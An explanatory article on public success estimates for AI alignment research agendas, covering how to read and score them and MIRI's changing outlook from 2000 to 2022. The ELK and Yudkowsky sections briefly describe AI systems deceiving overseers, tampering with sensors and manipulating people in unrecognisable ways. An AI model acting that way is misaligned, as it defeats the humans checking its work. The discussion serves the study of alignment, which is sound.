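# Stated success estimates for AI alignment research agendas and how they were revised

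## What a success estimate says and how to read one

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Many alignment researchers have said publicly how likely their work is to succeed. Some gave a probability, some set a deadline, and others said only that they were hopeful. All of these public statements are success estimates. They are relevant to decisions about which research to fund and how fast to build AI, but they are easy to misread because two researchers who both say "30%" may be answering different questions.

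The usual definition of alignment is that AI systems should behave in accordance with human intentions or values. Großmann (2026) gives this definition in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* before attacking it. Developers pursue alignment partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, conceded that people will not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than they are, and that it had no way to steer such a system.

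### The main research agendas

A research agenda is a set of connected research problems meant to make advanced AI safe, with an account of how solving them would help. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* catalogues the field by agenda. A typical entry gives that account, called the "theory of change", and the case the researchers plan for, such as a pessimistic or worst case. It also lists names, funders, critics and papers. Four agendas come up often in public success estimates.

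Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what agents, goals and good reasoning are. For instance, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, asked how an AI could keep its values stable while modifying itself. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2021) thought MIRI's questions were too narrow and wanted a theory that also covered bacteria, cats and markets.

Scalable oversight methods let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, usually by using other AI systems to help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

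Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information it has, rather than what a human judge would believe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that posed the problem, considers the main difficulty to be mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Its 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show under different plans. Some plans tamper with the cameras, so the picture looks fine whatever happens in the room. The model's predictions account for the tampering, and the problem is how to train the model to report it.

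Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) recommends it as a way to get causal evidence about a model's reasoning, which is hard to get from training on human preferences or adversarial testing.

### Four quantities that people confuse

When somebody asks whether an agenda will succeed, the answer may be any of four probabilities: that the researchers reach their own technical goal, that they reach it before the arrival of AI that would be dangerous without it, that reaching it is enough to make AI safe, or that AI causes a catastrophe.

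Suppose a researcher is building a lie detector for AI models. She thinks it has a 50% chance of working reliably if her field gets all the time it needs. She assigns 20 of those 50 percentage points to the detector working only after companies have deployed the systems that needed it, which leaves a 30% chance that it works in time. Even then, a company could ignore the alarms, or an AI system could do great harm without lying. She gives a detector that works in time a 50% chance of being enough, so the overall chance of success is half of 30%, or 15%.

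Her probability of catastrophe is 40%, rather than 85%, because a future can go well without the lie detector. She gives a 15% chance that the lie detector prevents catastrophe and a 45% chance that things go well for some other reason, because a rival agenda worked, governments slowed development, or the models turned out to be honest without much effort. The three outcomes add up to 100%, and her four numbers are consistent.

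A journalist who hears only the 15% may write that she expects disaster with 85% probability, and one who hears only the 50% may write that alignment is a coin toss. Even the question "is your goal enough?" has two answers, 50% if it assumes a detector in time and 15% if it does not, and speakers seldom make clear which they mean. If she came to expect dangerous AI sooner, her 30% and her 15% would both fall even if the research were going no worse, but her 50% would not change.

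Some writers see a wider gap than others between reaching an agenda's goal and making AI safe. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement by MIRI that development should stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem, and objects to the idea that there is a moment at which the problem is solved. He argues that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and that an aligned collective can still do damage once it faces competition and changing incentives. He also argues that general guarantees of alignment are unattainable, partly because of theorems in computer science. One of them states that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently general system, whether it satisfies a given non-trivial alignment property on all possible inputs. This second argument matters less for most agendas because, as he acknowledges, the theorems concern the worst case and researchers can solve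 narrow problems under restricted conditions. An agenda with a narrow goal could therefore have a high first probability and a low third one.

Catastrophe figures are the most quoted of the four and the least informative about any single agenda. Arb Research's table of five AI companies lists their leaders' stated probabilities of "AI doom", which range from about 0% to 25%. A leader could give a low figure because they trust the company's alignment research or because they doubt that AI will ever be dangerous. Some published figures cover only takeover risk, the probability that AI systems seize control from humanity, which is narrower than doom.

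### Numbers, words, deadlines and conduct

Wentworth gave his plan "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time", which puts his estimate above 50% but leaves open whether he meant 51% or 90%.

Most researchers state their estimates in words rather than numbers. OpenAI, for example, wrote in 2023 that it was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that readers attach very different degrees of confidence to terms such as "likely" and "possibly", and "optimistic" is just as vague. What researchers are optimistic about matters as much as how optimistic they are. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better on hard questions than either the assistant alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues call this an encouraging sign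 that scalable oversight "will be tractable to study with present models". This is a claim that researchers can run useful experiments now, but it is easy to misremember as a claim that scalable oversight will work.

A deadline gives a date but usually no probability. In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years, or by July 2027. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with one of the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, describes the plan to build a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research at about human level, then use it to solve the rest. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed, so it is unclear how much the date was a forecast and how much it was a target.

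The last form is conduct, such as an organisation closing a team or moving a budget, or a researcher leaving one agenda for another. OpenAI had promised the new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got it. OpenAI's leaders may not have believed in the agenda, but they may just as well have believed in it and wanted the chips more for products, or doubted that the team could use so many so early. Conduct is weaker evidence of what somebody believes than a plain statement of the belief, because it also depends on competing uses of money and people and on office politics.

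A research group's actions are harder to fake than its statements about its prospects. A hopeful sentence takes little effort to write, and authors can have reasons to sound more hopeful or more worried than they are. Computing power given to a safety team, however, can't be used for other projects. Actions are most useful as evidence when the group explains its reasons. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can name. It published the disappointing test results behind the decision, so outsiders can check whether the results justify it.

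### What to record about each statement

Readers can compare statements once they have recorded eight things about each: who spoke, when, the exact claim, what would count as success, the time limit, the conditions, the stated reasons, and any later revision. This format resembles the prediction form that staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, fill in when they recommend a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains that the form has fields for a confidence level, a claim, a date, and a later verdict. Public statements about alignment need more fields because the speaker has rarely defined success in advance.

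*The Plan* is unusually easy to enter. The last row of the table comes from a follow-up, *The Plan − 2022 Update*.

| Field | Entry for *The Plan* |
|---|---|
| Speaker | John Wentworth |
| Date | December 2021 |
| Exact claim | "Better than a 50/50 chance of working in time" |
| Meaning of success | Researchers sort out the basic confusions about agency, then build an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them |
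| Time limit | The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would kill us all; his median for AGI was "maybe 10-15 years", or about 2031 to 2036 |
| Conditions | The field gets a workable paradigm in roughly five years; if AGI looked only 18 to 24 months away, he would switch to building something from whatever he then understood |
| Stated reasons | MIRI's slow progress came from asking narrow questions; a general theory can draw on data from biology, economics and machine learning; understanding abstraction would unblock many other problems |
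| Later revision | In 2022 he kept human values as the main long-term target, but now took seriously easier targets for early superhuman AI, such as corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction) |

Wentworth's definition of "working" includes reaching an AI that acts on human values, so his figure is comparable to the invented researcher's 15%, not her 30%. That makes his claim much bolder than it first appears. The 2022 revision changed the goal, which a reader who tracked only the odds would have missed.

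OpenAI's deadline is harder to record because success depends on the judgment of a large group with no membership list and no vote. According to a footnote in the announcement, solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Interpretability researchers also define success differently from one another, so two of them could agree on every fact and still give odds of 80% and 5%. For example, the web edition of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes a "pragmatic" school that has given up on completely reverse-engineering a model and wants tools for concrete safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals.

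### Calibration, and why most claims have no score yet

Forecasters have a standard way to check stated probabilities. A person is well calibrated if the things to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration alone is cheap: somebody who says "50%" about every coin flip has it perfectly and knows nothing. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling apart what will happen from what will not. For *n* predictions, with *p* the stated probability of each event and *y* equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, the score is the average squared gap:

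Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, one who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and one who always says 50% gets 0.25. By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and scored 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. Prieto reads this as decent calibration with a weak ability to distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't. Events that staff gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight such predictions. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too.

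Most success estimates for alignment cannot be tested this way. Nobody can settle whether an agenda succeeded in time until dangerous AI arrives, and in the worst outcomes there may be nobody left to score the estimates. There are also too few estimates per person. Wentworth's "better than 50/50" will get a Brier score above 0.25 (worse) if his plan fails and below 0.25 (better) if it works, but a single score is almost useless as a test of calibration.

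Vague wording also makes a success estimate hard to check. Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead but could learn little from it, because many were too vague to judge and few came with a stated confidence. It is easy to check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but hard to check a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because "reliable" could mean many things. Estimates of the chance of "solving alignment" have the same problem, since that phrase is at least as vague.

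Claims about AI capabilities are much easier to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey answers with results on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

The best available test gives no evidence that people who do well on questions like these can also be trusted on long-range ones. In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong forecasting record) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On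 four AI benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-term risk.

A few alignment claims have near deadlines. Wentworth's five-year timeline for a workable paradigm ends in December 2026, and OpenAI's four-year timeline ends in July 2027. Neither will be easy to judge, because Wentworth allowed that he might have a paradigm nobody else had adopted, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

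## Early hopes for the mathematics of agents, 2000–2017

Agent foundations came out of an organisation that first set out to build a superhuman AI as fast as it could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, proposed the organisation in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). "Singularity" was his word for the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He wanted the organisation to write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and redesigns itself until it is far more intelligent. It opened in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and became MIRI in 2013.

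Yudkowsky saw AI as the remedy for the danger that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. He set a target date of 2010, with 2005 preferable, and said this was the probable deadline for finishing in time, not the most likely date. He wrote that the institute might miss it with a couple of dozen staff, but that "given unlimited time, we can probably get all the way to the Singularity".

In the mailing-list message *Re: Posthuman Politics*, Yudkowsky (2001) drew his expected date for the Singularity as a curve that peaks at 2008–2010 and falls below 5% at 2005 and 2020. The curve does not estimate whether the Singularity would go well.

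### Why Yudkowsky decided he had been too confident

In 1997 Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would be moral. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he later attributed this error to a "mysterious" view of morality. By 2001 he was working on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent goals, but he still meant to press ahead. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he worked out what an AI built to his 1997 proposals would have done and concluded that it would have been lethal.

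He gave several reasons for his overconfidence. He had gone six years without revising his views. AI researchers respected people who were ready to write code, so saying "I don't know how to do this yet" lowered his status. He had also measured himself against rival projects, although even the best project could fail if the problem was too hard for all of them. He had mentioned the risk of a fundamental mistake in his arguments but had not believed he could make one.

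He stopped planning to write code and decided not to proceed until he knew it was safe. He changed his mind because he re-examined his plan, not because an experiment had failed, and he did not give a probability of success for either the old plan or the new one.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that the new plan was risky too. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI. Another commenter replied that there was no point in being the first to build a powerful AI without knowing it was friendly. MIRI's critics returned to Legg's objection for years.

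### What "medium probability" meant

Around 2013, a user of the web forum LessWrong asked why Yudkowsky and others believed MIRI had a "medium probability of success" (*How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*). In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky defined success as actually constructing a Friendly AI, though he would not count his life wasted if others reused MIRI's work. He was hopeful because almost nobody else was working on the problem, and he saw no reason to expect a problem to be hard just because it was important. When a commenter pressed him on the odds, he said that people occasionally manage things that look impossible, and that he had no way to put a probability on it.

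Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, thought MIRI's existence had reduced the risk of an existential catastrophe, but by less than 10%, and that "medium" was a big overestimate of MIRI's chance of making the difference. He still thought MIRI worth funding, because even a small reduction in such a risk is very valuable. Part of his reasoning was that AI systems might solve the safety problem themselves. If 10 to 50 people could solve it in under 50 years, he argued, then 100 to 500 AI systems that were only slightly superhuman but ran 1,200 times faster could do it in less than a month. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted this because he expected such systems to be better at making AI more capable than at the philosophical parts of the safety problem.

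Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, said in 2016 that he thought the phrase came from an argument about whether people should ignore tiny probabilities, like the chance of winning a lottery. In that argument, "medium" meant any probability too big to ignore, such as 1% or 10%, so anyone who had taken it to mean about 50% was badly misled. Soares did not think MIRI's odds of making the first AGI designs easy to align were "stellar", but he was comfortable saying they were higher than 1%, a lower bound that rules out very little. He also guessed that humanity as a whole had a "fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars".

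### The case for theory before building

MIRI moved to full-time technical research in 2013. Its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a programme with six supporting papers. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the overview itself (2014), which MIRI retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2016 to distinguish this agenda from a newer one.

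Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing cannot justify confidence in a system smarter than its designers. In one of their examples, an evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution. They expected a superintelligent system to find stranger ones, so they wanted a formal account of what problem the system is solving and why its method should work.

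Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their model for how theory helps. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. Nobody could build that player, since the tree is far too big, but the idea let programmers see what their shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the same for general intelligence. They accepted that in many fields application had come before theory, and claimed only that theory must come first where mistakes can kill people.

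They called the largest part of the programme "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD, and divided it into four problems:

- **Realistic world-models.** Standard theories of ideal learning place the learner outside the world it observes, whereas a real AI is part of the world. It must also find the things it cares about in its own model. An AI told to make diamond, defined in terms of atoms, has to recognise diamond even if its physics has no simple atoms in it.
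- **Decision theory.** What should an ideal agent choose, for instance when other agents can predict its choice?
- **Logical uncertainty.** How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it lacks the time to prove or refute?
- **Vingean reflection.** How can an agent reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself?

The rest of the programme covered how to build AI that tolerates its designers' errors, which included work on corrigibility, and AI that learns what to value. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few others studied, and that people could not safely hand over to AI systems.

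They gave no probability of success. They wrote that the research would make aligned systems "easier" to design, whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. This goal was more modest than building a Friendly AI, though it is unclear whether MIRI had given up on building one. In the comments on *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the alignment field, Wei Dai maintained that in 2016 MIRI still planned to build the AI itself. He based this on a plan from about 2013 and what a former MIRI researcher later told him, but others doubted it.

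### Trusting a successor, and Löb's theorem

Vingean reflection includes a problem that is simple to state. Suppose an AI called A acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor, B, which is smarter and follows the same rule. A cannot check B's actions one at a time, because it cannot foresee what a smarter system will do. It needs a general argument:

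1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore every action B takes is safe.

Most people who trust T would accept line 2 without a thought. A has to prove it inside T, however, and there it runs into a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem holds for any such system that can do basic arithmetic:

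If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

Let φ be "action *b* is safe". If T could prove line 2 for every action, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every action is safe, including setting off a bomb, so T would be useless as a test of safety. If T is a good test, A cannot prove line 2 and so cannot approve B by this argument.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "if T proves ψ, then φ". Assume that T proves □φ → φ, and reason inside T. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because that is what ψ states. T also proves that it proves ψ, since it can check any proof that exists. T therefore proves φ, and by the assumption φ is true. This shows that if T proves ψ, then φ. That statement is ψ itself, so T has proved ψ, and φ follows.

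A could avoid the obstacle by using a stronger system than B does. If A's system is T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true", A can approve a successor that relies on T alone. But B then has no such axiom for approving its own successor. An AI that starts with a hundred layers of these axioms can begin a chain of a hundred successors, each with one layer fewer than the last, but the final one can't approve another. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

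The theorem shows that the most obvious formal account of safe self-improvement fails, and MIRI's researchers inferred that nobody understood the subject well enough to rely on it. The theorem does not show that self-improving AI must go wrong, because no practical AI acts only on formal proofs. It is also unclear whether a better account would help with real systems. One early contributor to research on cooperation between agents that use Löb's theorem wrote in the 2026 discussion that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems now in development, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy".

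### Logical induction

The agenda's best-known result concerned logical uncertainty. In *New paper: "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems"*, published in July 2016, MIRI promised news of "a major breakthrough". Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published *Logical Induction* that September.

Garrabrant and colleagues' method treats belief as a market. A contract on each mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the contract's price, between $0 and $1, serves as the statement's probability. Suppose the market prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for a long series of distant digits. If sevens make up a tenth of the digits, as they seem to, a trader can sell these contracts and earn an average of about 20 cents on each. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices never let a trader with an efficiently computable strategy make unlimited profits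 while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. They also proved that such a reasoner's beliefs settle over time, that it learns patterns in mathematics before it can prove them, and that it comes to trust its own future beliefs.

The last property bears on the successor problem but does not solve it. A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals, so the theory does not explain how an AI could check that a differently designed successor will have the same goals. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply in the long run.

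In 2015, Soares listed five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In 2016, he counted logical induction as serious progress on two, maybe three, which beat his stated hopes by several years. He called the result a good sign but left MIRI's priorities largely unchanged. In the same round of answers, he gave the figure of "higher than 1%", but he had published no earlier figure to compare it with. MIRI had meanwhile decided to spend about half its time on a new machine learning agenda, which Soares attributed mainly to new researchers with their own views. MIRI's leaders still expressed pessimism in later years.

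### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, whose work it found unusually hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all on highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed four of the papers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the HRAD agenda.

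Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Open Philanthropy called the second judgment particularly tentative and gave no probability for either. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The main exception was a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on systems that reason about computations like their own, which its outside reviewer found technically impressive. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

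MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not its progress was substantial, unless they had much more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the research. But MIRI could have explained poor reviews the same way if its agenda was making no progress, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to settle the matter. MIRI's prediction gives less reason to discount the advisers' view of the research's relevance, because that view depended on the kind of AI they expected. The advisers' opinions of MIRI varied, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

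Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave it $500,000 for one year, which was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI 2016). It gave the money partly because it was unsure of its negative verdict and partly to recognize MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem.

### Dewey's probabilities and MIRI's reply

Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, put numbers on his doubts. They answer different questions:

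| Dewey's figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| "25%?" | HRAD will be applicable to advanced AI systems |
| "75%?" | Other research, especially on AI that learns to reason from people, looks more promising than HRAD |
| "something like a 20% credence" | If HRAD matured and people did relatively little other alignment research, it would significantly help them build aligned AI around the time advanced AI becomes possible |
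| "around 10%" | The same, if people also did a reasonable amount of other alignment research |

Dewey thought the 10% was the figure that mattered for decisions. It assumes that HRAD has already reached "a high level of maturity", and he did not say how likely that was, so it is not an estimate of MIRI's chance of success. Someone who gave MIRI a 30% chance of reaching that level in time would put the overall chance of HRAD significantly helping at 3%. "Significantly help" is also a lower bar than making AI safe.

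His main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. HRAD also had few strong advocates among AI researchers, including those who cared about safety. He thought Christiano's proposal to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was a better option. Such a system would need only a rough model of what people want in order to check with them before doing anything drastic. He did not put the chance that MIRI was closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%, because he respected its staff and their record.

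Soares replied that Dewey's summary of the case for HRAD was decent, and gave no competing estimate. He worried about early design choices that look small but prove very hard to undo. He compared them to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws. He did not expect advanced AI to need a proof of safety or bug-free code. He also thought Dewey had picked a poor precedent in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, because it mostly combined existing ideas in the field. He considered the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes a fairer guide to what basic theory can do.

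Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposal was concrete enough to criticise and that MIRI would later face many of the same difficulties. Neither could point to a test that would settle the disagreement. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still counted HRAD among the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

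One of Dewey's reasons weakened later in 2017, when a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* describes the review as a significant update, because Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic. It now thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", although most of the advice it had received still left it sceptical. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate. The increase was partly unrelated to the research, as Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

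## MIRI lowers its expectations, 2018–2025

In late 2018, MIRI's leaders still thought they had a good chance of finishing in time. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough fundamental confusion about alignment before anyone built and deployed AGI, and could pass the results to the people who would need them. He said this depended on hiring good engineers quickly.

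His goal was "deconfusion", which he described as being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he had been baffled that eight plus infinity is still infinity. By 20 he no longer was, because mathematicians had worked out better concepts that he could learn. He wanted future AI developers to inherit equally clear concepts of optimisation and goals, though they would still have to use them. He was not predicting that MIRI would build an aligned AI, or that AI would be safe.

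The hope rested mainly on research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Companies train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. The resulting systems are very hard to understand. MIRI wanted to build capable AI on a different foundation that would be transparent from the start, and its researchers wrote software to test their ideas. MIRI also continued its work on agent foundations.

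Soares gave several reasons for optimism. He said engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up the research, whereas earlier work had needed a rare type of mathematician. Separate lines of work were turning out to be connected, and he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the successor problem, which MIRI called "tiling agents". He conceded that the case for the new research was mostly abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations.

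Outsiders could not check most of this, because MIRI had decided to keep its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares argued that researchers think more freely when they don't have to worry that an idea might help somebody build dangerous AI. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including making it harder for donors to tell whether MIRI's work deserved support.

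### The 2017 research "largely failed"

By the end of 2019 MIRI had hired eight of the roughly ten researchers it had planned to add in two years, so a shortage of recruits probably does not explain its later setbacks. That December it described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

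Soares did not know whether the fault lay in how MIRI had carried out the work, in the difficulty of the subject or in the underlying theory. Only the difficulty of the subject would be bad news for other people's alignment research. Because the work was private, outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. Some at MIRI still hoped to rescue the project.

He also thought that MIRI was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. He named no date and cited no new AI system. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about most other proposals in the field, and they remained so after losing faith in their own. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for approaches with "better odds of resulting in a solution".

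Some of the staff on the failed project left, some tried to save it, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI did not cut back its agent foundations research. It named two theoretical results from that year as its most interesting public work. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

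### Yudkowsky's case against the whole field

In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from an anonymous group in an online chat, which MIRI published that November. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out "through hard work alone". He could only suggest preparing for a "miracle", meaning a favourable surprise that contradicted some part of his model of the problem.

He thought the main obstacle was technical. He argued that whoever builds AGI first has between three months and two years before somebody else builds it too. To prevent a catastrophe in that time, the first group needs an AI powerful enough to stop all the others, and nobody knows how to align a system that powerful so quickly. Even if two careful companies hold back, a less careful one or an intelligence agency with stolen code will go ahead.

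Yudkowsky did not expect safety training on weak systems to carry over to strong ones. He predicted that if developers trained a weak AI to stop producing anything people recognise as manipulation, a far more intelligent version would find forms that people can't recognise, because general planning ability would scale up better than the fix. Developers could not correct the mistake by retraining if it had already killed them. One participant replied that systems would need deeper fixes than that to be useful at all, and that designers would probably see warning signs earlier.

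He also rejected the leading alternatives to MIRI's work. Asked about scalable oversight, he said an untrustworthy superintelligence could write false arguments that fool the people checking them, even if those people had AI help, so they would need grounds to trust it before reading anything it wrote. He credited Christiano with trying to have foundational ideas but thought those ideas were all wrong. He said Christopher Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, would get "far too little done far too late".

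Part of the change came from AI progress. Yudkowsky had found it "very unpleasantly surprising" how simple a system could be and still learn general skills, and how fast such systems improved with more computing power. That year, Soares put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 85%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he also agreed with an Open Philanthropy researcher that the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5%, but thought the figure "much too low".

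The chat was one of several that MIRI released to explain its pessimism. MIRI (2021) collected debates between its staff and researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and ARC. MIRI published the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, in March 2022.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that doubling its chances of survival would take them only "from 0% to 0%". He said that MIRI had not solved the problem, that Christiano's schemes could not work before somebody built lethal AI, and that interpretability would at best produce a speculative warning that managers would ignore. He recalled fighting hardest when the chance of survival had seemed to be around 50%. By that account his estimate had fallen very far, although he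 had not published the 50% as a forecast at the time.

He suggested that people should work for "dignity" rather than survival, and defined one point of dignity as an increase of one in the log odds of humanity's survival, log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that humanity survives. A project that raises *p* from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, as does one that raises it from 33% to 50%. People who think the situation is nearly hopeless can use this measure to compare projects, and schemes that work only if some convenient assumption is true score poorly on it.

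The post's April 1 date caused confusion. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" but adds that it previews what he might need to say later. When the reader presses him, he replies that people must decide by working out what is true.

A MIRI colleague then posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares had approved. The colleague wrote that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view in his usual colloquial style, so readers should not take "0%" literally. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to share his outlook. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample is small, but it shows that estimates of the chance of success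 within MIRI ranged from 2% to 34%.

The colleague also reported that in 2014 Soares gave humanity a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, whose cooperative spirit impressed him. It fell again when the political situation worsened and he decided that some of the key people understood less than he had thought. None of these changes came from a research result. Because the estimate was already low in 2014, MIRI's outlook did not decline steadily from confidence to despair.

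Many readers objected more to the attitude than to the odds. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and should maximise its log odds of survival, but rejected the slogan as demotivating.

### The turn to policy

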